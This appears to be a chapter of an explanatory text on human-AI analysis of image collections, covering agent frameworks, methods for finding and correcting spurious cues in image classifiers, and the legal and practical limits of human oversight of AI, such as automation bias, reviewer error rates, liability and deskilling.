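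Fixed labels are poorly suited to an investigator's search because the developer of a classifier chooses them before she has opened the collection, while her categories depend on what she finds there. One photograph can belong to "white van", "harbour" and "after the robbery" at once, and "after the robbery" depends on facts about the case that no image model has. The boundary of a category may also depend on its purpose. For example, a toy van matters only if somebody used it to hide something.

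Exquisitor lets the user define a new category by example, but it builds that category from fixed visual concepts. More than three million of the photographs in the collection were no longer on Flickr, and each had been replaced by the same "not found" picture. Of its fixed concepts, the network associated "menu" most strongly with this picture.

Changing a category also makes old judgements unreliable. Once the investigator wants only vans with ladders, the plain vans she marked as relevant an hour ago become incorrect training examples for the classifier. Khan and colleagues compared users who kept adding examples with users who kept a small set and replaced weak examples with better ones. No strategy was best for every collection and task, but a few typical examples sometimes worked better than many. A system could therefore prompt her to review her old judgements whenever she redefines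 a category.

### Agents between the expert and the models

In a version of their paper dated June 2026, Worring, Zahálka, van den Elzen, Fischer and Keim propose a framework for systems that support this kind of work with foundation models. They argue that text is too narrow a channel for analysis, and that foundation models tend to pursue one strategy and then abandon it at the first sign of doubt from the user. Their framework places a layer of specialised agents between the expert and the models. Each agent handles one kind of action (analysis, search, query or generation) and can present its results visually. A coordinator agent divides the expert's goal into smaller ones and passes them on.

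The agents send requests to the models through prompt templates, which are standard requests with blanks to fill in. For example, a template might read, "Find images that resemble [image] and date from [period], and give a reason for each." A template also specifies the format of the reply, so a developer could replace one model with a newer one without redesigning the rest of the system. A machine-readable description of charts, controls and interactions serves a similar purpose for the user interface.

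The framework has two main loops. In the strategy loop, the agents delegate work to the models, which return results with an account of the steps they took. The agents use both to improve later requests. In the guidance and trust loop, the expert specifies what she wants, inspects the results and gives feedback, while the agents recommend what to do next. They may point out a possibility, offer several options, or propose a single step for her to accept or reject.

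| Interface area | What Worring and colleagues want it to show | What the investigator might see |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Results, in a form that she can change | Photographs of the van on a map |
| Process | Ways through the collection and progress towards the goal | Folders that no search has reached |
| Knowledge | Facts and relations, with their origin | A link between the van and an address |
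| Trust | The model's reasons, confidence and past performance | The reason for a match and the system's error rate |

Guidance can point the expert to parts of the collection she has hardly explored. This directly addresses the problem of images that never appear, but it helps only if the software's map of the collection includes what she cares about. The coordinator also introduces a new risk, because if it divides her goal badly, it can leave out a line of inquiry before any search begins.

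The proposal for the trust area is weaker because it relies partly on attention maps and written rationales, which do not reliably show what drove an output. Showing investigators the system's error rate on similar material would be more informative, because it would help them decide how many results to check.

The framework is a conceptual proposal that Worring and colleagues developed from earlier models in nearly a hundred person-hours of discussion. They call full evaluation of multimedia analytics an open problem. Error rates and completion times suit tasks with a known answer, but an investigator may succeed by discovering a question she hadn't thought to ask. An earlier method by Zahálka and others, Analytic Quality, simulates users and estimates how much insight they gain over time. Worring and colleagues say it does not transfer directly to foundation models, because people now interact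 with systems differently.

### Recording who supplied a finding

The framework's most practical idea is to record where each piece of knowledge came from. The record states whether a person or a model supplied it, and whether it rests on an explicit source or on what a model absorbed in training. The investigator's record might look like this, with a column added for whether anyone has checked the finding:

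| Finding | Supplied by | Basis | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van has a roof ladder | Search agent | Image 41,207 | Yes, by the investigator |
| The van belongs to the suspect's brother | Investigator | Vehicle register | Yes |
| The photograph shows the old harbour | Foundation model | Training, no source | No |
| There are no other photographs of the van | Search agent | The 500 images it returned | No |

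Without such a record, an investigator can mistake a guess for a fact. Suppose an agent uses the unchecked harbour entry to draw the van's route, and the route passes the brother's warehouse. The investigator might take this as confirmation that the photograph shows the harbour, although the route depends on that guess. A record would let her trace the route back to the entry and check it. But the record can't show whether an entry is right, and "yes" in the last column may mean only that somebody clicked a button.

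### Estimating what the search missed

The last entry in the table is a claim about images that nobody has seen. The investigator can test it by drawing a random sample from the images that the system did not return. Suppose it returned 500 of the 100,000 images, she samples 300 of the remaining 99,500, and none of them is relevant. If a share p of the remaining images is relevant, the chance of that result is about

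(1 − p)^300

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.01, so she can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of the remaining 99,500 images are relevant. But 1 percent is 995 images, so the search could have missed more relevant images than it returned. If 400 of the 500 returned images are relevant, the search has a precision of 80 percent but may have found only 400 of 1,395 relevant images, or 29 percent.

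When a sample contains no relevant images, dividing 3 by the sample size gives roughly the same limit. To lower the limit to about 100 images, she would need a sample of 3,000 with no relevant images, which would take just over four hours to check at five seconds per image, compared with 25 minutes for the sample of 300. If the sample of 300 contains three relevant images instead of none, the rest of the collection probably holds between 200 and 2,900, and she should use the three as new examples and continue the search.

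The calculation requires a random sample. Images just below the system's cut-off may be a good place to look for more vans, but they can't support an estimate for the whole collection. The investigator must also recognise the relevant images in the sample. If she overlooks one in five, the limit rises from 995 to about 1,240. If she has redefined the category since drawing the sample, she has to look through the 300 images again.

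Sampling is of little use when a single photograph could decide the case. A random sample of 300 from 99,500 images has a 0.3 percent chance of including that photograph. An investigator would do better to narrow the search, such as by the date of the crime or to the phone most likely to hold the photograph.

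## Finding and correcting what the model wrongly relies on

When an investigator marks search results, she changes what the software shows her next. Stopping a model from relying on a spurious cue is harder, because somebody has to find the cue first.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found one in photographs of horses. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching his trainer's reactions. They compared a neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately in the test photographs. To see why, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score and works back through the model. At each step, it divides the relevance Rⱼ of a unit among the units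 that feed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j, and h runs over all the units that feed into j. If a unit with relevance 0.6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes back 0.4 and 0.2. The scores that reach the pixels add up to the model's output.

The network's map marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector map marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". This reliance on the tag had not shown up in test accuracy because the test photographs had the same tags.

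### Sorting maps into groups

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated part of the work:

1. The software computes a map for every image of interest, such as all the horses.
2. It shrinks the maps to the same small size.
3. It groups similar maps by spectral clustering, which links each map to the ones most like it and looks for sets with many links inside and few between them.
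4. It estimates how many groups are clearly separate from the eigenvalues of this network of links, where a large jump between one value and the next indicates well-separated groups.
5. A person looks at the few groups that result and judges whether each one reflects a valid way of recognising the object.

The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps formed four groups. One marked horses and riders, another marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked the source tag.

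The method also found a spurious cue in the neural network, whose horse maps had looked sound. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders of the others. The padding on aeroplane images was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. A bright border is much easier to dismiss on one map than when it recurs across a whole group.

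The tag produced two groups because it appears in different places in portrait and landscape photographs. A cue with no fixed position, such as a chest drain that can enter on either side, might therefore spread over many groups and be harder to notice. A person still has to recognise that what a group has in common is irrelevant.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Discoveries like these don't show how often explanations miss a cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) investigated this by planting cues themselves. They used hand X-rays sorted by stage of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty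 got the tag "MGH".

To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had put in other classes. They concluded that the model relied on the cue if it then moved more than 85 percent of these images to the cue's class. The comparison models, which did not rely on the cue, moved fewer than 10 percent.

Attribution maps could reveal the tag to someone who already suspected it and examined a tagged image. For the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 (1 means identical), depending on the method. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21.

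The maps also gave false positives. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more for a model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for one that relied on it (0.71). A user who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the model relies on it.

If the user doesn't suspect the tag, she may examine only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps for such images from flawed models with those from sound ones and concluded that the maps gave no clear sign of the problem. For the hand X-rays, three of the four methods had similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a user rarely has a sound model to compare with, and she couldn't tell from a difference alone that a tag had caused it.

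Two other kinds of explanation had the same limitation. TCAV, the concept test described earlier, detected the tag only if someone thought to test "tag" as a concept. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected the model's error on a given image. They identified tagged training images, but the user had to start from a tagged image and notice what the results had in common.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious cues. These are the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

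| | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the flawed model, and only when they had been given a warning. Even without a warning, though, people shown a map or concepts rated the flawed model 3 and the sound model 4, so some of them may have noticed a problem. Influential training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much, which looks more like general doubt.

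These people were not subject experts, and a radiologist might recognise sooner that a hospital tag is irrelevant. But expertise does not guarantee this, as the earlier experiment with clinicians and a systematically biased model showed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and suggests that some may be effective. A separate test with users is needed to find out whether a person would then notice the cue.

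### Looking for cues without suspecting them

Newer methods try to find the cue for the user. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs the classifier but none of its training images. The system adjusts a text prompt until an image generator produces pictures that the classifier confidently assigns to a chosen class. A multimodal model then captions 50 of these pictures, and another copy of the model uses the captions to write a report on the classifier's likely biases.

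Carnemolla and colleagues tested the reports on classifiers that sort faces into people in their twenties and people in their fifties. For one classifier, the training data had too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. People rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average, but the researchers had told them about the bias beforehand, so the ratings can't show whether someone who didn't suspect the bias would notice it from a report.

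In another part of the study, 100 people compared the generated pictures with heatmaps of what the classifier used. DEXTER's pictures matched the heatmaps in meaning and context more often than those of an earlier method, which did better on shape, texture and colour. The participants judged only resemblance and did not have to find a fault.

In a more convincing check, on the classifier itself, Carnemolla and colleagues added the most prominent cue from each report to the image generator's prompt. The classifier responded more strongly to the resulting pictures, so the reports did name things that affected it. But the system can find only cues that the prompt can express and the generator can draw. A prompt probably couldn't describe a faint pattern left by one hospital's scanner, and the generator probably couldn't draw it.

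Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*, let users inspect an object detector in their own surroundings. An augmented-reality headset shows the detector's heatmap as coloured points on the real objects, updated about four times a second. The user can walk around an object, cover it or move it, and see how the heatmap changes. In one pantry, a detector set to find canned beans also responded to a can of pet food with a similar label.

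Sixteen people with machine-learning experience compared the headset view with heatmaps on recorded photographs. Thirteen preferred the headset view, although it required more effort. Trust in the detector did not differ significantly between the two. In interviews, some said they trusted the detector more because they understood when it failed, while one trusted it less after discovering more problems. The study relied on questionnaires and interviews and didn't count the faults people found. A stronger test would be to plant a cue in the detector, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and count how many users discover it.

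### Marking a region as irrelevant

Changing a concept's value corrects one prediction and leaves the model as it was. For a lasting correction, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let an expert mark the pixels that should not matter and added a penalty to the training:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term measures how wrong the model's answers are. In it, yₙₖ is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and pₙₖ is the probability the model gives that class. The second term penalizes the model when a small change to a pixel the expert has marked as irrelevant would change its probabilities. Aₙᵢ is 1 if she has marked pixel i of image n and 0 otherwise. The third term keeps the model's weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

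Ross and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits with a grey square of 16 pixels in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The model was right on 99.6 percent of the training images but only 55 percent of the test images, and it read one 7 as a 3 because of the square.

Take a training image of a 7, with invented values for the model's output. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.98, so the first term is only −log 0.98, or about 0.02. Ordinary training would find almost nothing to correct. The expert marks the 16 pixels of the square. If the gradient at each is 0.01 and λ₁ is 1,000, the second term is

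1,000 × 16 × 0.01² = 1.6

The penalty is now about 80 times the error in the answer. Halving the gradients in the square would cut the penalty to 0.4. The strokes of the 7 carry no penalty, so the model can lower its total loss by relying on them instead of the square. When the square was marked throughout the training data, test accuracy returned to about 96 percent, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

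*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) makes such corrections part of a loop called explanatory interactive learning. The model selects an image and shows an expert its label and explanation. The expert corrects the label if it is wrong, or, if the label is right but the explanation highlights an irrelevant region, marks that region. The software then either applies the gradient penalty or adds counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the same label but with the marked region altered. In a test on clothing pictures with misleading pixels, using a simulated annotator that made no mistakes, one counterexample per training image raised test accuracy from 48 to 82 percent, and three raised it to 85 percent.

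They also applied the penalty to a scientific problem, telling healthy sugar-beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. A network using hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary camera, classified the leaves almost perfectly, but its maps marked the agar, the gel the leaf pieces lay on. The table shows the accuracy averaged over the two classes, where guessing gives 50 percent.

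| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average of the non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The correction would have seemed to make the network worse if the tests had used only the original images. The uncorrected network did no better than guessing on images with the second replacement background.

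### When the correction fails

On ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves, the penalty did not fully remove the network's reliance on the background. A penalised model may also switch to a different cue. Ross and colleagues built small images that a model could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels at the top. The model always learned the corner rule until they penalised its use of the corners, and then it switched to the other rule. Both rules were valid in that experiment, but if a radiologist marks chest drains as irrelevant, the model could switch to another misleading cue, such as the wires of a heart monitor, which may be just as common in patients who have already had treatment.

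A correction can also change the explanation more than it changes the model. Schramowski and colleagues retrained a network that had relied on the horse tag, and its maps no longer marked the tag. Test accuracy fell from 78 to 73 percent, which isn't necessarily a bad sign, since the tag helps on test photographs that have it. But the retraining penalty acts on the same gradients that Grad-CAM uses to draw its maps, so the change in the maps is weak evidence that the network has stopped using the tag. Pasting the tag onto a car, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, would be a better check.

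This can happen in the earlier example, where either the lung edge or the drain is enough for a full score. On a film with both, the gradient at the drain is zero, so marking the drain adds no penalty and doesn't change the model. A counterexample with the drain painted out wouldn't help either, because the lung edge alone already gives the right answer. The developer needs films that show a drain but a healthy lung.

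An expert can't outline cues such as a colour tint or a blur that covers most of the image, though a developer can vary them in counterexamples. Where a drain crosses the edge of the lung, marking the drain also penalises the model for using valid evidence there.

### Measuring the result

The basic test after a correction is accuracy on images where the cue is absent or goes with the wrong label. The developer should also report accuracy separately for each combination of cue and label, because a single total can hide the change. In this invented example, the software reads 1,000 chest X-rays before and after a correction:

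| | Films | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 80 | 78 | 70 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 20 | 5 | 16 |
| No collapse, drain | 20 | 4 | 17 |
| No collapse, no drain | 880 | 871 | 853 |
| All films | 1,000 | 958 | 956 |

The total falls by two, but the software now finds 16 of the 20 untreated collapsed lungs instead of five. It also raises 18 more false alarms on ordinary healthy films, which the department would have to weigh against that gain. Twenty films are too few for a precise estimate, because finding 16 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 56 to 94 percent.

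Carnemolla and colleagues report a real case of this in a classifier that recognised blonde hair. It was right on 94.9 percent of faces overall but only 47.7 percent in the group where it did worst. Few of the blonde people in the training data were men. The researchers used DEXTER's words to sort the training images into groups, then retrained the classifier to do well on the worst group. Its average accuracy fell to 91.7 percent, but its accuracy in the worst group rose to 91.3 percent. The same training with groups labelled in advance gave 93.3 percent on average and 90.0 percent in the worst group.

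If the images used to tune the correction share the cue with the training images, the value of λ₁ that scores best may be one that leaves the model relying on the cue. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the error in the answers.

The last thing to measure is the expert's time. In the test with two rules, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 images to make the model switch, but only 50 when every batch of training images included marked ones. If a radiologist took 20 seconds to outline a drain, marking 1,000 images would take about five and a half hours, and marking 50 would take about 17 minutes. The test images had only 25 pixels, so chest X-rays may need far more marks. A hospital should compare the result with what it could achieve by using the same time to collect films of collapsed lungs without drains.

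## Human oversight in law and in the workplace

Even a corrected model makes mistakes, and the law often relies on a person to catch them. The main EU provision is Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

### What the law requires

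The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
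- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, because a radiologist can understand the bias and still accept a wrong label. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors she must catch, and it doesn't specify whether an interpretation tool must be faithful to the model. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that the list also omits the system's input, such as which X-ray views the software accepts. They expect that courts will have to decide what counts as effective oversight.

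For face searches, a stricter rule requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before an organisation acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and migration authorities if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, so an investigator with ten possible matches may still have to judge them alone.

Under the EU's AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, which include police tools for assessing the reliability of evidence. A police laboratory's deepfake detector would probably count as one. Software that reads medical images is usually high-risk because of the product it belongs to. The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally places software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it before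 sale. The AI Act treats AI products that need such an assessment as high-risk. The device rules also require makers to take users' training and working conditions into account and reduce the risk of use errors, which arguably include over-reliance.

American law exempts some decision-support software from medical device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a maker can't avoid regulation by adding an explanation to its chest X-ray product.

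The AI Act's oversight duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Both dates are at least a year later than originally planned. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, includes medical devices in the 2028 group.

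Article 86 of the Act lets a person ask an organisation to explain a decision that it based on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to show what drove the model's output. When ordinary medical-device software analyses a patient's scan, the patient usually has no such right, because Annex III doesn't list that use.

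Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. European regulators say in their guidance that token human involvement doesn't count, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An organisation whose staff approve every output may therefore still be subject to Article 22.

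### Can people do what the rules assume?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others emphasise officials' discretion or require meaningful human involvement. Green finds two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably. They also make faulty systems look acceptable by promising a safeguard that doesn't work. An agency can buy a poor system, assign an official to check it and hold that official responsible when it fails.

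Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could adopt the algorithm. A hospital following this approach would test whether radiologists catch the software's errors before relying on them to do so.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but reject the conclusion that human oversight is useless. They cite cases in which people caught errors. For example, a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and others found that staff at an American child-abuse hotline were less likely to follow risk scores that the software had miscalculated. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The failures in the table are invented examples.

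| Condition | What it means | How it could fail for a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the output or its effects | The ward acts on the alert before her correction arrives |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise a risk and what to do about it | Nobody has told her which films the software reads badly |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | She is too tired to concentrate at the end of a night shift |
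| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her pay depends on how many films she reports |

On this account, the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible. An official who could not have recognised an error would therefore not be to blame for missing it, even if her employer says otherwise. This supports Green's complaint about shifted accountability.

The conditions help explain why oversight fails, but they don't show that it works in a particular workplace. Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as knowing enough to achieve the relevant aims, so an employer may find out that a reviewer lacks it only when the reviewer misses errors. Their account is therefore compatible with Green's demand for evidence.

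*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on job design, adds that motivating and satisfying work could make people more likely to want to oversee a system well. That is plausible, but workshops can't show how many more errors people would catch as a result.

### When a reviewer adds errors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, including harm caused by human intervention. A reviewer can add more errors than she removes. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions a day and gets 20 wrong. The reviewer corrects 8 of these but wrongly overturns 1 percent of the 980 right decisions, or about 10. That leaves about 22 errors, two more than without her.

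If the system is wrong at rate e, and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors and overturns a share o of its right decisions, she reduces the number of errors only when

e × c > (1 − e) × o

If c is 0.4 and o is 0.01, e must exceed about 2.4 percent. The table shows results for the same reviewer checking a worse system and a better one.

| System's errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors caught | Right decisions overturned | Errors left |
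|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| 20 | 8 | 9.8 | 21.8 |
| 10 | 4 | 9.9 | 15.9 |

If the developer halves the system's errors from 20 to 10, the reviewer goes from adding about two errors a day to adding about six, because with the same skill she has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct decisions to spoil. Sterz and colleagues also mention the risk that people in badly designed jobs will override outputs just to feel needed.

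Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. Suppose the 20 errors are missed brain bleeds, and each wrong overturn sends a healthy patient for another scan. If a missed bleed is ten times as harmful as an extra scan, the reviewer reduces the total harm from 200 units to about 130, and the hospital should keep the reviewer.

### Rare errors and short looks

Over eight hours without a break, this reviewer has 29 seconds per decision and gets a wrong one every 24 minutes on average. People find it hard to stay alert for events this rare. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour.

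People are also more likely to miss things when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among radiologists by adding mammograms with known cancers to a screening centre's normal workload. The radiologists missed 30 percent of those cancers, compared with 12 percent when radiologists read the same mammograms in a test where half the cases had cancer.

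This seems to happen partly because people become more willing to conclude that nothing is there. That would also reduce false alarms, so a reviewer who expects few errors might catch fewer wrong decisions but also overturn fewer right ones. The experiments did not test people checking a machine's output, and seeing the machine's answer could make them even less careful. Sterz and colleagues note that people who work with a reliable system have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere, and that a long period without bad consequences can lead to "learned carelessness". The reviewer's catch rate might therefore fall below 40 percent as the system improves, which would make the last row of the table too optimistic.

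Workload makes this worse. Green says overseers have many cases to review on tight schedules (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). At two minutes each, reviewing about 1,000 decisions would take 33 hours, or slightly more than four eight-hour working days. An employer who bought the system to save labour has little reason to pay for that time.

### Liability for a missed bleed

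A person who oversees a system may also face a lawsuit when she disagrees with it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan that AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. According to AJMC (2026), the patient was then treated for a suspected stroke with a clot-dissolving drug that worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible injury.

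The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and nearly 75 percent of participants found that he had breached his duty of care. In the other, he read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, and 53 percent found a breach.

The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the second reading protected the radiologist without helping the patient. The versions also differed both in the number of readings and in whether the radiologist had formed an opinion without AI. A third version, with two readings after the AI's alert, would show which difference mattered to the jurors. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses, and their verdict might depend on what those witnesses said about normal practice.

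Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC that reading scans twice would take more time but reduce liability when a radiologist misses something. A hospital might accept the extra time to reduce its liability, but the results of Agarwal and colleagues give little reason to expect that radiologists will make better diagnoses if they read a scan before seeing the AI's advice.

In an earlier experiment that Xi and Shroff (2025) describe, potential jurors also held a radiologist more liable for a missed finding when the AI had detected it. They were more lenient when they saw data on the AI's accuracy. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, says such judgements give radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then undergo unnecessary scans and tests. *Radiologist burnout* adds that some institutions keep the AI's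 findings permanently with the images, which would make a disagreement easy for a lawyer to find.

Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm involving AI. In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41 percent expected the radiologist to bear responsibility, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### Losing the skill to check

To correct a system, people must be able to judge the images without it, and they may lose that skill if they always have help. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks suspected polyps on live video of the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced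 it. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warns against blaming AI alone. In an interview with The Hospitalist, the Polish researchers argued that the fall indicated "a genuine change in behavior" because it occurred at several centres and among most of the doctors. They also reported that detection rates fell more at centres where they had started higher. Chance could also produce that pattern, because a centre that happens to have an unusually good three months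 will tend to do worse in the next three.

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) used 5,013 colonoscopies to compare 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

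| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they used AI was significant. After adjustment for patients and other factors, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after the AI was removed as before it was introduced (odds ratio 1.03, 95 percent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). But they had gained well over a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

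For the experienced endoscopists, who are closer to the Polish group, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, so a substantial loss remains possible. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

AI might help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study covered only six endoscopists, so differences in individual ability could easily explain the result.

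### Testing whether oversight works

An organisation can find out how many errors its reviewers catch by seeding the normal queue with cases whose output is known to be wrong. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into baggage X-rays. The seeded errors should resemble the system's real ones. For example, if the software tends to miss collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, a hospital should use X-rays showing collapsed lungs in such patients, labelled "normal". The hospital should also make sure that no seeded report reaches a patient's record.

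A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors a reviewer catches. The reviewer in the example would have to catch 49 percent of the system's errors to offset the ones she adds. If she catches 20 of 50 seeded errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 55 percent. If she catches 80 of 200, the range narrows to about 33 to 47 percent, which is below the 49 percent she needs. Seeding 200 errors at four a day would take ten working weeks. It would also raise the daily number of errors from 20 to 24, and the reviewer may be more alert if she knows about the test. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that practising on a system's errors helps people to spot them later, so she should see the seeded errors she missed.

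Override audits measure the harm that reviewers do by having an expert judge a sample of the cases where the reviewer and the machine disagreed. The expert doesn't know which of them gave each answer. If there are only two possible answers and all errors are equally harmful, a reviewer reduces errors only when more than half of her overrides are right. In the example, only 8 of about 18 overrides are right. The expert should also judge a random sample of the decisions that the reviewer accepted, because the 12 errors she missed are among those decisions.

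An audit can discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues warn that staff who have to file a report each time they override the system may stop doing so, even when they think it is wrong. Requiring the same paperwork for accepted and rejected outputs would reduce this effect.

A hospital can also record each clinician's first reading before the advice appears. These records show when the advice changed an answer, and they let the hospital track each clinician's unaided accuracy over time, which would reveal a loss of skill. But a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland. Most hospitals would therefore have to pool results from several doctors or several hospitals.

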